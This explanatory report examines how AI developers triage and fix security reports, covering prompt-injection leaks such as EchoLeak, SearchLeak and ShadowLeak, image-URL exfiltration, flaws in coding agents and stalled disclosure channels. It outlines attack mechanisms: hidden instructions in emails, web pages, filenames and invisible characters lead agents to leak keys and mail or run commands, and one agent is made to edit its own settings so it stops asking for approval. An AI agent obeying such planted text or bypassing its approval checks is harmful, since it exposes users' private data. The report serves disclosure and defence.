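Companies kept releasing products with the same weakness after the first fixes. GitHub Copilot Chat had it again in 2025, when a researcher used GitHub's own image-delivery service to send out private code and passwords. MintMCP says GitHub received the report in June and fixed the flaw on 14 August by disabling images in Copilot Chat. The 2024 case involved a code editor extension, so the earlier fix may not have covered every version of the product. SC Media reported that a similar leak in Google's Gemini Enterprise took from June to November 2025 to resolve.

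Lists of permitted domains were often the weak point. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought it and received customer data there. The email app Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, and an attacker could use a form to collect the contents of a user's emails. Willison credits Superhuman with treating the report as a high-priority incident.

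In a more serious case, the start-up Aim Security found that an attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending the victim an email, even if the victim clicked nothing. It named the vulnerability EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May, and took about five months in all to fix the flaw.

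Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said the delay was partly because the attack was new, and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. This is only partly convincing, because although the full chain of attacks was new, Microsoft had known about the image leak since Rehberger's report on Bing Chat in April 2023. Willison explains in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Copilot filtered the usual notation for images but missed a less common one. Copilot's list of permitted domains also included a Microsoft Teams domain that would forward a request to any address.

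In June 2026, the security company Varonis published a related attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which it called SearchLeak. The victim had to click one link, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so spam filters and cautious users had little reason to distrust it. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes three weaknesses that the attack combined:

- Copilot treated the search text inside the link as instructions, so the attacker could tell it to search the victim's mailbox and put what it found in an image address.
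- Microsoft's filter made images harmless only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still arriving.
- The permitted list included Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from any address a user supplies, so Bing passed the data on to the attacker.

The attack could reach anything the victim could open through Copilot, including emails, meeting notes and company files. A stolen security code might still be valid when the attacker received it.

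Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The flaw scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard industry scale, which counts as medium, partly because the victim had to click. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use. Taler gives no date for the original report, so it's unclear how long the fix took. Microsoft took about five months, from August 2025 to January 2026, to patch Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack Taler found in the consumer version of Copilot.

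SearchLeak also shows why a list of permitted domains needs regular review. Microsoft's 2023 list for Bing Chat included Bing too, which was reasonable if the aim was to let the chatbot display its own pictures. But a company that trusts a whole domain also trusts every service on it that can pass a request to somebody else.

Google responded differently when a researcher reported the image leak in its AI code editor, Antigravity, in November 2025. The researcher said Google labelled the report "intended behavior". Willison notes that Google's bug hunters page listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that the company was working to fix, so such reports were ineligible for a reward.

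The leak still worked in June 2026, when Odson and Morris (2026) used it to steal a secret key from a test computer. Antigravity asked the user for permission first, but it described the action as generating a "visual debug token" and didn't show the command it would run or the address that would receive the key, so the user approved it. In *Faking the Pipeline*, a post written for the bounty programme 0DIN, Odson and Morris say AI companies now often classify this kind of leak as expected behaviour, partly because they assume a person will notice the danger before approving the action.

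## Where do reports get stuck?

Reports about AI products often seem to get stuck before anyone who could fix the problem reads them. In the cases below, one report waited seven weeks for a human reply, one researcher tried nine channels without reaching an engineer, and the first reviewers rejected two reports that OpenAI later accepted.

All of these cases involve OpenAI, but they don't show that OpenAI handles reports worse than its competitors. ChatGPT attracts many researchers, and people are more likely to write about a report that went wrong. The cases show where reports can fail, but not how often they do.

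### No human reply

On 29 May 2025, a security researcher sent OpenAI an encrypted email about what looked like a serious leak. The researcher was using one of OpenAI's models to transcribe long audio files, and instead of a transcript, the model sometimes returned text that read like ChatGPT's answers to other people. The only reply was an automatic acknowledgement, and a second email on 10 June got no answer from a person either. On 15 July, 47 days after the first email, the researcher published a warning without technical details, and OpenAI's security team replied the next morning.

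A bug had deleted the model's input and the model had made up the text, so the team had not found a leak. But OpenAI could not have known that in May without reading the email, and a real leak would have stayed open for the same seven weeks.

An OpenAI employee publicly acknowledged that the company had taken a while to respond, and encouraged researchers to use the bug bounty. The researcher had avoided the bounty because its terms seemed to forbid publication, even after a fix. A second employee replied that in practice OpenAI was happy for researchers to publish once it had dealt with a problem. That may well be true, but researchers have to accept the written terms before they can find out.

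Tenable had trouble even finding someone at OpenAI to report a vulnerability to. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025) describes a way to steal what ChatGPT remembers about a user by hiding instructions in the comments on a popular website. Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. On 30 December, OpenAI support referred Tenable to Bugcrowd twice more, although Tenable had explained that it could not use the platform. The second message described the bug bounty program as the only way OpenAI could help. Then a member of staff wrote that Tenable was using the right address, and Tenable sent the full report that day.

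Tenable's report to OpenAI stalled even after OpenAI added a person to the conversation on 3 January. Tenable asked for an update six times between 12 January and 16 March but logged no answer, and the flaw was still unfixed when Tenable published its findings.

Two weeks before this exchange, OpenAI had accepted another Tenable report by email the same day. That report was about ChatGPT's check on web addresses. The difference in response may have depended on who read the message.

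### The wrong addressee

In January 2025, the security researcher Benjamin Flesch found a flaw in ChatGPT's crawler, the program that fetches web pages for the chatbot. The crawler accepted any number of links in a single request and visited them all at once, even if they all led to the same website. An attacker could use this to flood another site with traffic from OpenAI's servers. Flesch rated the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10.

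His advisory, which the AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces, lists everyone he tried to tell. He described the replies in more detail on the forum Hacker News, where he comments as bflesch.

| Channel | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd | Bugcrowd's staff asked for videos and screenshots; no response from OpenAI |
| The email address in OpenAI's security.txt file | An automatic reply that the mailbox was no longer in use and that he should go to Bugcrowd |
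| OpenAI's engineers, through GitHub | No response |
| OpenAI's privacy team | A reply, which he took to be AI-written, pointing to a help page |
| OpenAI's customer support | The same |
| Microsoft's security and abuse addresses | No response |
| Microsoft's online forms for reporting attacks | Case closed about half an hour later |
| Contacts for Microsoft's Azure network | No response |
| Cloudflare, through HackerOne | HackerOne closed the report as "informative" and would not pass it on |

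Flesch contacted Microsoft because the crawler ran on its servers, and Cloudflare because ChatGPT's traffic passes through its network. By his account, he found the flaw in ten minutes and then spent a week trying to reach a human. He published the advisory on 10 January. OpenAI later disabled the vulnerable part of the service. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports his view that the companies ignored or dismissed him until the press covered the flaw.

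Most of the details come from Flesch, who was plainly angry. A week is also short for coordinated disclosure, and some of the people he wrote to had little reason to act. Cloudflare doesn't write ChatGPT's code. Microsoft could see only the small amount of traffic he had aimed at his own server, which he concedes would not have looked like an attack.

The two official channels are much harder to excuse. OpenAI's published address for reports sent him to Bugcrowd, and he says Bugcrowd's staff would not run his one-line demonstration or forward it to OpenAI. If the mailbox was still out of use that May, that would also explain why nobody answered the email about the apparent leak.

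A company can reduce the risk of losing reports when it retires a reporting channel. When Anthropic closed its old disclosure programme in 2026, it put links to the new one at the top of the page and continued to triage the reports it already had.

### Rejection by a contractor

On 17 November 2025, the AI security company PromptArmor reported a Markdown image leak in OpenAI's log viewer. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models use this web page to read the models' responses to app users.

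PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows how the leak could happen even in an app with good defences. Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to check customers' identities, and a web page the tool reads contains an attacker's hidden instructions. The instructions make the model write an image address containing the customer's passport number and finances. The app detects the danger, refuses to display the answer and flags it for review, which makes a developer more likely to open the log. When a developer opens it, OpenAI's log viewer loads the image and the attacker receives the data.

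Bugcrowd's triagers asked PromptArmor for clarification several times. PromptArmor sent step-by-step instructions on 20 November and answered questions on 24, 25 and 26 November, but the triagers closed the report as "not applicable" on 4 December. PromptArmor then published an article to warn OpenAI's customers. After seeing the article, OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability and reopened the report on 22 January 2026, which was 66 days after PromptArmor first sent it. A fix was under way by then.

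OpenAI had not seen the original report, because its contractor, Bugcrowd, had handled it. When a contractor wrongly closes a report, the company can't correct the mistake unless the researcher reaches the company some other way.

PromptArmor was fairly forgiving about the triage, noting that prompt injection reports are hard to fit into existing categories. Because the attack began with a manipulated model, the triagers may have concluded that the report was about the model's behaviour, which OpenAI's bounty mostly excludes. But the part that needed fixing was an ordinary web page. OpenAI had been working on the same kind of leak in ChatGPT since 2023, so an engineer who knew about that work would probably have recognised this one.

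### Is it a leak or an invention?

A triager who receives a screenshot of a chatbot displaying a stranger's medical records has to work out whether it shows a data breach or a hallucination, and the two can look identical. On a conventional website, such records almost certainly came from a database, but a chatbot can generate a convincing record of a patient who does not exist.

The email case of May 2025 turned out to be a hallucination. OpenAI's transcription service could accept only a limited number of audio tokens. Recordings close to the maximum length of 1,500 seconds sometimes exceeded that limit, and the service then dropped the entire input without reporting an error, so the model received a blank request. It generated a more or less random first token, then another that fitted the first, and continued until it had written a fluent answer to a question the user had not asked.

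The researcher had tried to rule this out. One of the answers was a financial analysis of an obscure but real company in Kazakhstan, with ratios and headings in Cyrillic. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search, it replied that it had no such data. The researcher concluded that the figures must have come from another user's session.

This test could not settle the question because a model's answers are not reliable evidence of what was in its training data, and a model that lacks the real figures can still generate false ones. After OpenAI's explanation, the researcher checked the numbers against public filings and found they did not match. Most were suspiciously round, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000. The researcher accepted the explanation and apologised.

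Adam Uzonyi's *URGENT* (2026) describes a case from that year in which ChatGPT, during ordinary use, showed Uzonyi what appeared to be another person's health records. A reviewer closed Uzonyi's first report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. The second report was marked "duplicate". After Uzonyi filed a third, OpenAI reopened the case because a broader internal review had confirmed an underlying technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the problem, gave the report Bugcrowd's top priority rating, P1, and paid $2,000.

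It remains unclear whether the records belonged to a real patient. Uzonyi writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic, but in his chronology he writes that OpenAI did not. The chronology is more believable, because in its message OpenAI acknowledged only output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". The rating and payment are good evidence that the security problem was real, but they don't show whose data he saw or whether it was a real person's.

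Uzonyi suggests two possible causes. ChatGPT may have mixed up stored computations from two users' requests, or its file search may have failed to restrict results to the right user's files. He could not test either idea because he had no access to OpenAI's systems. Neither is far-fetched, since the redis-py bug of March 2023 showed people the titles of strangers' conversations.

Some kinds of evidence are much better than others at telling a leak from an invention:

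| Evidence | Who can obtain it | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the exact input the model received | The company | Strong: a blank input points to invention, and another user's text in the input proves a leak |
| A match with another user's stored conversation or file | The company | Very strong if the matching passage is long and unusual |
| A long random string, planted in one test account, that appears in another | The researcher | Very strong, because a model could not guess it, but the leak has to be repeatable |
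| Similar text in response to a deliberately blank request | The researcher | Suggests invention |
| Private facts that turn out to be true | The researcher, with help from the person concerned | Strong, but checking them may invade that person's privacy |
| Public facts that turn out to be true | Anyone | Weak, because the model may have learned them in training or found them online |
| Fluent, detailed and consistent text | Anyone | Very weak, because models routinely invent it |
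| The model's own account of where the text came from | Anyone | Almost none |

The best evidence is in the company's logs, which the researcher can't see and an outside triager may not be able to see either. The researcher can help by sending the exact time, the account and any request number, so someone with access can find the right record.

Uzonyi recommends that a reviewer with access to the logs look at every report of this kind before anyone closes it as not reproducible. Retrying the prompt is a poor substitute, because a leak that depends on what another user was doing at the time may never recur. He also argues that triagers should treat specific, consistent personal details as a reason to check the logs. The Kazakh company shows that such details prove very little by themselves, but they could still justify a check. Looking up a single request would probably have resolved the email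 case in a day.

### Reports that moved quickly

On 15 April 2025, Tenable reported that a link to ChatGPT could contain a ready-made question, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the page opened. An attacker could put instructions in a link and wait for someone to click it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records that Tenable tried to contact OpenAI again on 21 April. The next day, OpenAI released a fix to 1% of users, and on 30 April it told Tenable that everyone had it.

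That would have been a complete fix in 15 days, but on 6 May Tenable found that the problem was still there. OpenAI asked for more information and then for suggested fixes. Tenable sent some, asked twice for updates, and said it would publish on 14 July, 90 days after its first report. On 11 July, OpenAI replied that it had improved its check on web addresses and added protection against automatic submission. The process took 87 days, so only the first response was fast. Still, OpenAI answered questions and kept working on the problem, which it had apparently not done with Tenable's reports from December.

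Hacktron, a security company, got a much quicker result in 2026. Three of its researchers, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), describe in *Hacking OpenAI* how they took control of OpenAI's public help forum and used a weakness in its login system to enter employees' ChatGPT accounts, some of which were connected to OpenAI's private code.

The researchers reported the break-in through Bugcrowd on the morning of Saturday 25 July. That afternoon they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. This proved how far an attacker could get, and the researchers didn't need to read anything confidential to prove it. They added this to the report, messaged friends at OpenAI on X, and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix that night, about 14 hours after the first submission. According to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*,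 OpenAI reduced what the forum's login tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions.

The forum's supplier, Discourse, was also fast. It answered on Sunday, had a fix ready on Monday and published a security notice on Tuesday. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September.

In both cases, and with the account takeover flaw that Gal Nagli reported in March 2023, OpenAI's staff knew about the problem early and could fix it by changing ordinary software on their own servers, without retraining a model.

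But the type of flaw can't fully explain why some reports get stuck. Flesch and PromptArmor also reported problems in ordinary software and supplied demonstrations that anyone could repeat. OpenAI acted on both reports once its staff knew about them. The main difference was that Hacktron had friends at OpenAI who could bypass the queue. Flesch also tried to contact employees directly, but had no such friends there.

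Getting through to staff was not always enough either, as Tenable's unanswered messages show. Urgency probably mattered too. Hacktron had reached OpenAI's own code, which no employee could mistake for a quirk of the model. A flaw that let attackers steal a user's saved memories through a comment on a website was also serious, but OpenAI would have found it easier to postpone fixing.

Hacktron's success is an awkward model for other researchers. When OpenAI paid the reward, it said that its bounty program explicitly excluded testing the forum and that the reward was only for the weakness on OpenAI's side. Researchers who stayed strictly within scope could not have produced the same proof.

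### The view from the triage desk

Triagers have good reasons to be sceptical. Elastic Security Labs' *Agents vs. agents* (2026) estimates that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a typical report, because checking a claim often means setting up a copy of the product. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Reviewing them all at that rate would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Analysts spend most of their time on reports they eventually close as informative or not applicable.

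Many valid reports describe a vulnerability the company already knows about. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's engineers use its models to look for vulnerabilities in its products. They may therefore find a bug shortly before an outsider does. The outsider usually can't check this, so the label "duplicate" can look like an excuse, though it is probably often true. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic is seeing more independent discoveries of the same vulnerabilities as models improve.

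Bad reports have also become harder to recognise at a glance. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for people who handle reports about Google's browser code, lists signs that an AI wrote a report without proper checking. Some of these reports cite an irrelevant CVE or a nonexistent section of a technical standard. Others include a demonstration that calls functions that don't exist or contains no code. A triager has to know the product well to notice some of these signs.

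The number of reports rose suddenly in early 2026. Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug bounty program, received more than four times as many submissions over three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or low-quality AI output, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) dates the change to February and calls January the end of a "human-only submission era".

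That description is too neat. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced in January that they were ending their bounty on HackerOne because of AI-written reports. But the rough date is still useful, because the flood came too late to explain what happened to Flesch in January 2025, to the email that May or to PromptArmor that November. Those failures came from unread mail and mistaken triage when the workload was closer to normal. In TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* (2025), Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd said that AI had not yet caused a significant rise in poor reports.

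AI developers' own programmes have since come under the same pressure. In March 2026, Google warned that many AI-written reports to its open-source bounty contained made-up ways to trigger a bug or described bugs with little effect on security. It began to require better proof for some reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Google still went ahead with the pause in October, and has promised an update in early 2027. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, points out that Google had spent much of the year promoting AI as a way to find bugs faster. The pause did not affect Google's bounty for AI products.

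AI is evidently helping people find real vulnerabilities as well as imaginary ones. Microsoft paid for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, and the number of researchers it paid rose from 344 to 562, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Some of the growth came from a wider bounty scope, but AI also drove a sharp increase in reports in the second half of the year.

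Valid reports form a separate queue, because engineers have to fix what triagers accept. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September. By September, each report was competing with far more others for engineers' attention.

Anthropic has run into the same limit as a sender of reports. Its Project Glasswing uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the project had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Of the 7,349 findings in the project's public register in early November, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received through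 the project, and 19 of those were not vulnerabilities. Small triage teams will struggle to check the reports they receive if a leading AI company can't check its own findings fast enough.

Companies and platforms are responding with more automation and stricter demands for proof. HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty program, and its AI agents automatically close reports that are clearly spam or duplicates. Elastic's AI system triages a report for about $2 and agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 past reports, although a person still makes the final decision. Agreement with past decisions is an imperfect measure because those decisions can be wrong, and a system that learned from how PromptArmor's report was handled before January 2026 would have learned to reject it.

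Google now prefers short reports that contain little more than a working demonstration, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). OpenAI now pays a bonus for good reports and says that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly present the bonus as a response to AI-written reports.

These rules make sense for most software and would suit a report like Hacktron's very well, but they are a poor fit for a leak that appears once and can't be repeated on demand. Uzonyi's third report had "URGENT" in its title and wrongly called the problem a prompt injection. A tired triager or an automatic filter could easily have mistaken it for spam.

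## Why do some reported flaws stay open, and do the fixes last?

A reported flaw in an AI product may stay open because the developer thinks a fix would make the product less useful, considers the risk the user's responsibility, or stops answering the researcher. Flaws that rely on prompt injection also tend to come back. Developers usually block one way of doing damage, but attackers can still manipulate the model, so they look for another.

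### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published almost daily posts about vulnerabilities in AI tools, mostly coding agents, which write and run code for a developer. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) reported that every coding agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities. Some vendors had fixed the flaws within days, while others had ignored his reports for months.

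Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which name 15 products. The last post demonstrates an experimental AI virus. Of the other 28, at least 10 describe flaws the developer had fixed before Rehberger published, and at least 13 describe flaws that were still open. The table covers those 23 posts.

| Product | Posts | Status at publication | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | Open after at least nine months | No answer to recent requests for an update |
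| OpenHands | 2 | Open after almost five months | Acknowledged in March, then no reply until the first post appeared |
| Devin | 3 | Open after more than 120 days | Acknowledged, then no reply |
| Jules (Google) | 3 | Not fully fixed after about 12 weeks | Asked to see the posts in advance, gave no status |
| Windsurf | 3 | Open after about 12 weeks | Acknowledged, then no reply |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 1 | Open after 53 days | Closed as "Not Applicable" on the day of the report |
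| Claude Code | 1 | Fixed in 11 days | Rated high severity; CVE |
| Anthropic's file server | 1 | Fixed during a rewrite | Already tracking the problem |
| Cursor | 1 | Resolved in 7 days, released 22 days later | CVE |
| Amp | 3 | Fixed, one of them within days | Quick reply |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 | Fixed | CVE |
| Amazon Q | 2 | Fixed, one of them in 24 days | No CVE at the time |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 1 | Fixed by 5 August | No CVE |

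Six of the 13 open posts concerned reports more than 120 days old. The other seven concerned reports no more than three months old, so some of those developers were still within the customary 90 days.

The only outright refusal among the 13 was OpenAI's reply about Codex. In most of the other cases, Rehberger got an acknowledgement and then heard nothing more. Cognition, which makes Devin, acknowledged his reports within days but never answered his questions about a fix, according to Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. The company behind OpenHands had not triaged his report after 17 days, and he had to complain in a public ticket before it promised to look (Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* gives the full timeline). Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* mentions that Windsurf had recently lost its chief executive and core members of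 its team, so it may have had nobody free to work on a fix.

No one appears to have published the share of outsiders' reports that AI developers fix. Rehberger's posts suggest somewhere between a third and a half, but he chose the products himself and was not trying to measure a rate. Cobalt's figure of 38.4% covers serious vulnerabilities that its paid testers found in customers' AI systems. Google's figure of one in six covers every report its generative AI programme received in its first year, including invalid ones. These figures measure such different things that averaging them would be meaningless.

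### No single bug to patch

OpenAI said it excluded model safety problems from its first bug bounty because it could not fix them directly, as it can with ordinary bugs.

In February 2024, Rehberger told Google that its Gemini models could follow instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. Google accepted the report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. About 18 months later, the company had still not dealt with the problem in the models or in the API that other products use to access them, according to Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. The flaw had become more dangerous in the meantime, because Gemini 2.5 was more capable than the early models and often followed the hidden instructions.

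However, a developer can often protect a product without changing the model. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had the same weakness when it used models such as Claude. According to Embrace the Red's *Amp Code* posts, Sourcegraph fixed it, even though it does not make Claude. Google makes both Gemini and Jules, the coding agent in which Rehberger demonstrated the attack, so it could have added a defence in at least two places. Boucher's group at Cambridge had recommended removing hidden characters from text before it reached a model in 2021.

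Anthropic took a similar route when Microsoft privately reported a leak in the version of Claude Code that handles tasks on GitHub. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026), published after the fix, explains that Claude Code removed secret keys from the environment where it ran commands, but its file-reading tool could still open a system file that contained them. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in a comment and have the agent read out a key. Anthropic blocked access to files of this kind, which closed the leak without addressing prompt injection itself.

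A developer can sometimes repair the model quickly. In April 2025, Tenable reported that Gemini could leak a user's name, location and other saved details through a link in its answer. *TRA-2025-23* (2025) records that Google rolled back the vulnerable model and paid a bounty six days after the report. A rollback is only possible when an older version without the flaw exists, and users lose any improvements in the newer one.

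### Risk built into the feature

Some developers say the danger is inherent in what the product does. Five days after Rehberger's first post on OpenHands, the project's blog published something like a reply, *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025). In it, Brennan called the problem a major dilemma and gave the example of curl, a common command for fetching web pages. An agent that can use curl can read a stranger's instructions and send private data out.

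This is a good argument about curl, but it doesn't apply to the flaw in Rehberger's first OpenHands post, because a coding agent can do its work without loading images from unknown servers. OpenHands loaded images from any server, so an attacker could use an image address to steal a developer's GitHub access token.

Researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot command-line tool download and run malware without the user's approval. In *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, sarelta reports that GitHub validated the findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". GitHub also said it might make the tool stricter later.

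That answer is hard to reconcile with how Microsoft handled GitHub Copilot in its code editor, VS Code. An attacker could also run commands without approval there, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw and gave it a CVE. The label "known issue" also doesn't indicate how dangerous a flaw is. Google used it for data theft in its code editor Antigravity, where the image leak still worked months later.

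### The cost in usefulness

Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed Rehberger's first 15 posts, ten of which described flaws still open. He thought that fixing most of the open flaws would make the tools much less useful, and that some systems were "simply insecure as designed".

His reading fits agents that work alone. Devin, OpenHands and Jules can all run commands and connect to the internet, and people who give them a task expect to come back to finished work. An agent that stopped for permission before every command would lose much of its appeal. Amazon Q normally has a developer at the keyboard, so an extra question is less disruptive. Amazon fixed one of the tool's leaks by making it ask before running two network commands, ping and dig, as AWS (2025) explains in a security bulletin.

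But Willison's explanation doesn't work for image leaks. Devin, OpenHands, Jules and Windsurf all had one, and Embrace the Red's *Google Jules* says such leaks are quite easy to fix. Amp's developers had already fixed theirs. Cognition, Google and Windsurf gave Rehberger no reason, but lack of staff or attention seems at least as likely as a belief that images were too useful to restrict.

Codex is harder to judge. Its internet access is off by default, but a user who turns it on can let Codex download the software a project needs from a preset list of 71 domains. Embrace the Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* found that the list included azure.com, where anyone can rent a server. Rehberger rented one, hid instructions in a GitHub issue and took control of the machine running Codex.

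Removing azure.com might have broken some downloads, but users who needed it could have added it back, since Codex also accepts custom lists. OpenAI clearly warned users about internet access in general, but a user could easily assume that OpenAI considered the domains on a preset list safe.

### The user approved it

In October 2025, the security company Checkmarx reported two related leaks to Microsoft and Google, but neither company fixed the problem. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* reproduces both companies' replies.

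In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, hidden instructions on a web page made the assistant load an image whose address contained a secret key from the developer's computer. Microsoft acknowledged the report on 15 October, wrote on 28 October that engineers were still working on it, and closed it on 4 November. Microsoft argued that the attack required several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably on other systems, and came with warnings. The company also assumed that people review and trust the code they choose to run.

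Google's Gemini does not load images from outside servers, so Checkmarx used an ordinary link, which the user had to click. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but gave a different reason in its letter, saying the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Google removes links it already knows to be malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain.

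Google's decision is easier to defend than Microsoft's. People expect a chatbot to give them links, and a careful user can check one before clicking. Checkmarx called the answer acceptable as long as users get a warning. Microsoft had treated image leaks as vulnerabilities in Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, so its refusal looks inconsistent, unless the demonstration did fail elsewhere.

Tenable got an answer like Microsoft's when it reported that an attacker could hide instructions for GitHub Copilot Chat in a file's name. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says there will be no fix because the vendor relies on Workspace Trust, a feature that lets users decide whether to trust a project. The argument is somewhat persuasive here because the victim had to approve one or more actions, and an attacker who wanted fewer approvals had to add more suspicious files.

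Anthropic took responsibility for fixing a similar risk. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a malicious project could run commands and steal a key when a developer opened it in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the flaws, and they received CVEs. A developer may trust a project enough to read its code without expecting its settings to run a program.

Asking for approval also gives little protection if users can't see what they are approving. In Google's Gemini command-line tool, researchers hid commands that stole data by putting them after a harmless command and a long stretch of blank space. Google's security team said its protection for the tool centred on sandboxing, which confines a program to limit the damage it can do. Google still released a version that shows the commands and asks for explicit approval of anything suspicious, according to ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s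 new Gemini CLI tool could’ve allowed hackers to exfiltrate data*.

Other products weaken approval by their design. Jules approves its own plan if the user does not respond within a set time, which was two minutes when Rehberger last checked (Embrace the Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*). An attacker could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings so that it stopped asking for approval. People also get tired of being asked. 0DIN's *Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* found that Cursor's repeated requests encouraged users to approve a broad type of command once, which then let the agent do almost anything in the terminal.

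### Harm limited to the user's own session

Google has long excluded most jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session. This is reasonable when the result is a rude or false answer.

Memory features make it harder to separate safety issues from security concerns. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a prompt injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. A month later, he sent a demonstration in which the planted memory made ChatGPT leak data in later chats, and OpenAI fixed that vulnerability in September.

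Both reports concerned the same ability to write to memory. The first apparently showed only that the model would store something untrue, and why that mattered became clear only with a second demonstration. OpenAI could reasonably ask for evidence of harm, but an experienced reviewer might have guessed that instructions stored in memory would affect the next conversation.

Embrace the Red's *Windsurf* found almost the same weakness in Windsurf the following year. Windsurf created memories without asking the user, so an attacker could store instructions in them too.

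### A fault in another company's component

Companies can also point to each other when one company's model or code runs inside another's product.

Google built Antigravity from Windsurf's code, which it had licensed for about $2.4 billion, and some of Windsurf's vulnerabilities came with the code. Rehberger had reported several to Windsurf in May 2025. Google released Antigravity that November, and Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* found that it could still leak data through images and through a tool for reading web pages. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether Windsurf passed on the reports. But Rehberger had described the leaks publicly in August, three months before the release, so Google could have checked for them.

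Google did not blame Windsurf, and its public list of known issues at least tells users what they are accepting.

When many products share a component, it can be unclear who should fix a flaw. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE* describes vulnerabilities that OX Security published in April 2026. OX traced them to one design decision in Anthropic's software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. In Windsurf, text from an attacker could silently change the file that lists the user's tools, and Anthropic's kit then started whatever program the file named.

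Windsurf could have protected its users by asking them before changing the file. A change in Anthropic's kit might have protected users of many products, but it could also have broken tools that relied on the existing behaviour. Users are safer with both fixes.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware reported a vulnerability, which it named ShadowLeak, to OpenAI. The vulnerability affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that could search a user's Gmail account as well as the web.

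The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions in tiny or white-on-white text. When Deep Research later went through the inbox, it followed those instructions. It collected private information, added it to the end of a web address and opened that address, which sent the information to the attacker. This happened on OpenAI's servers, so a company whose employee had data stolen would see nothing unusual on its own network.

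OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). CIO Influence wrote that Radware learned of the fix on 3 September, 77 days after reporting the flaw.

After the fix, ChatGPT could open only addresses it had been given, and it could not add a name, a search term or anything else to them. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* explains that this blocked ShadowLeak because the attack worked by adding the stolen information to an address.

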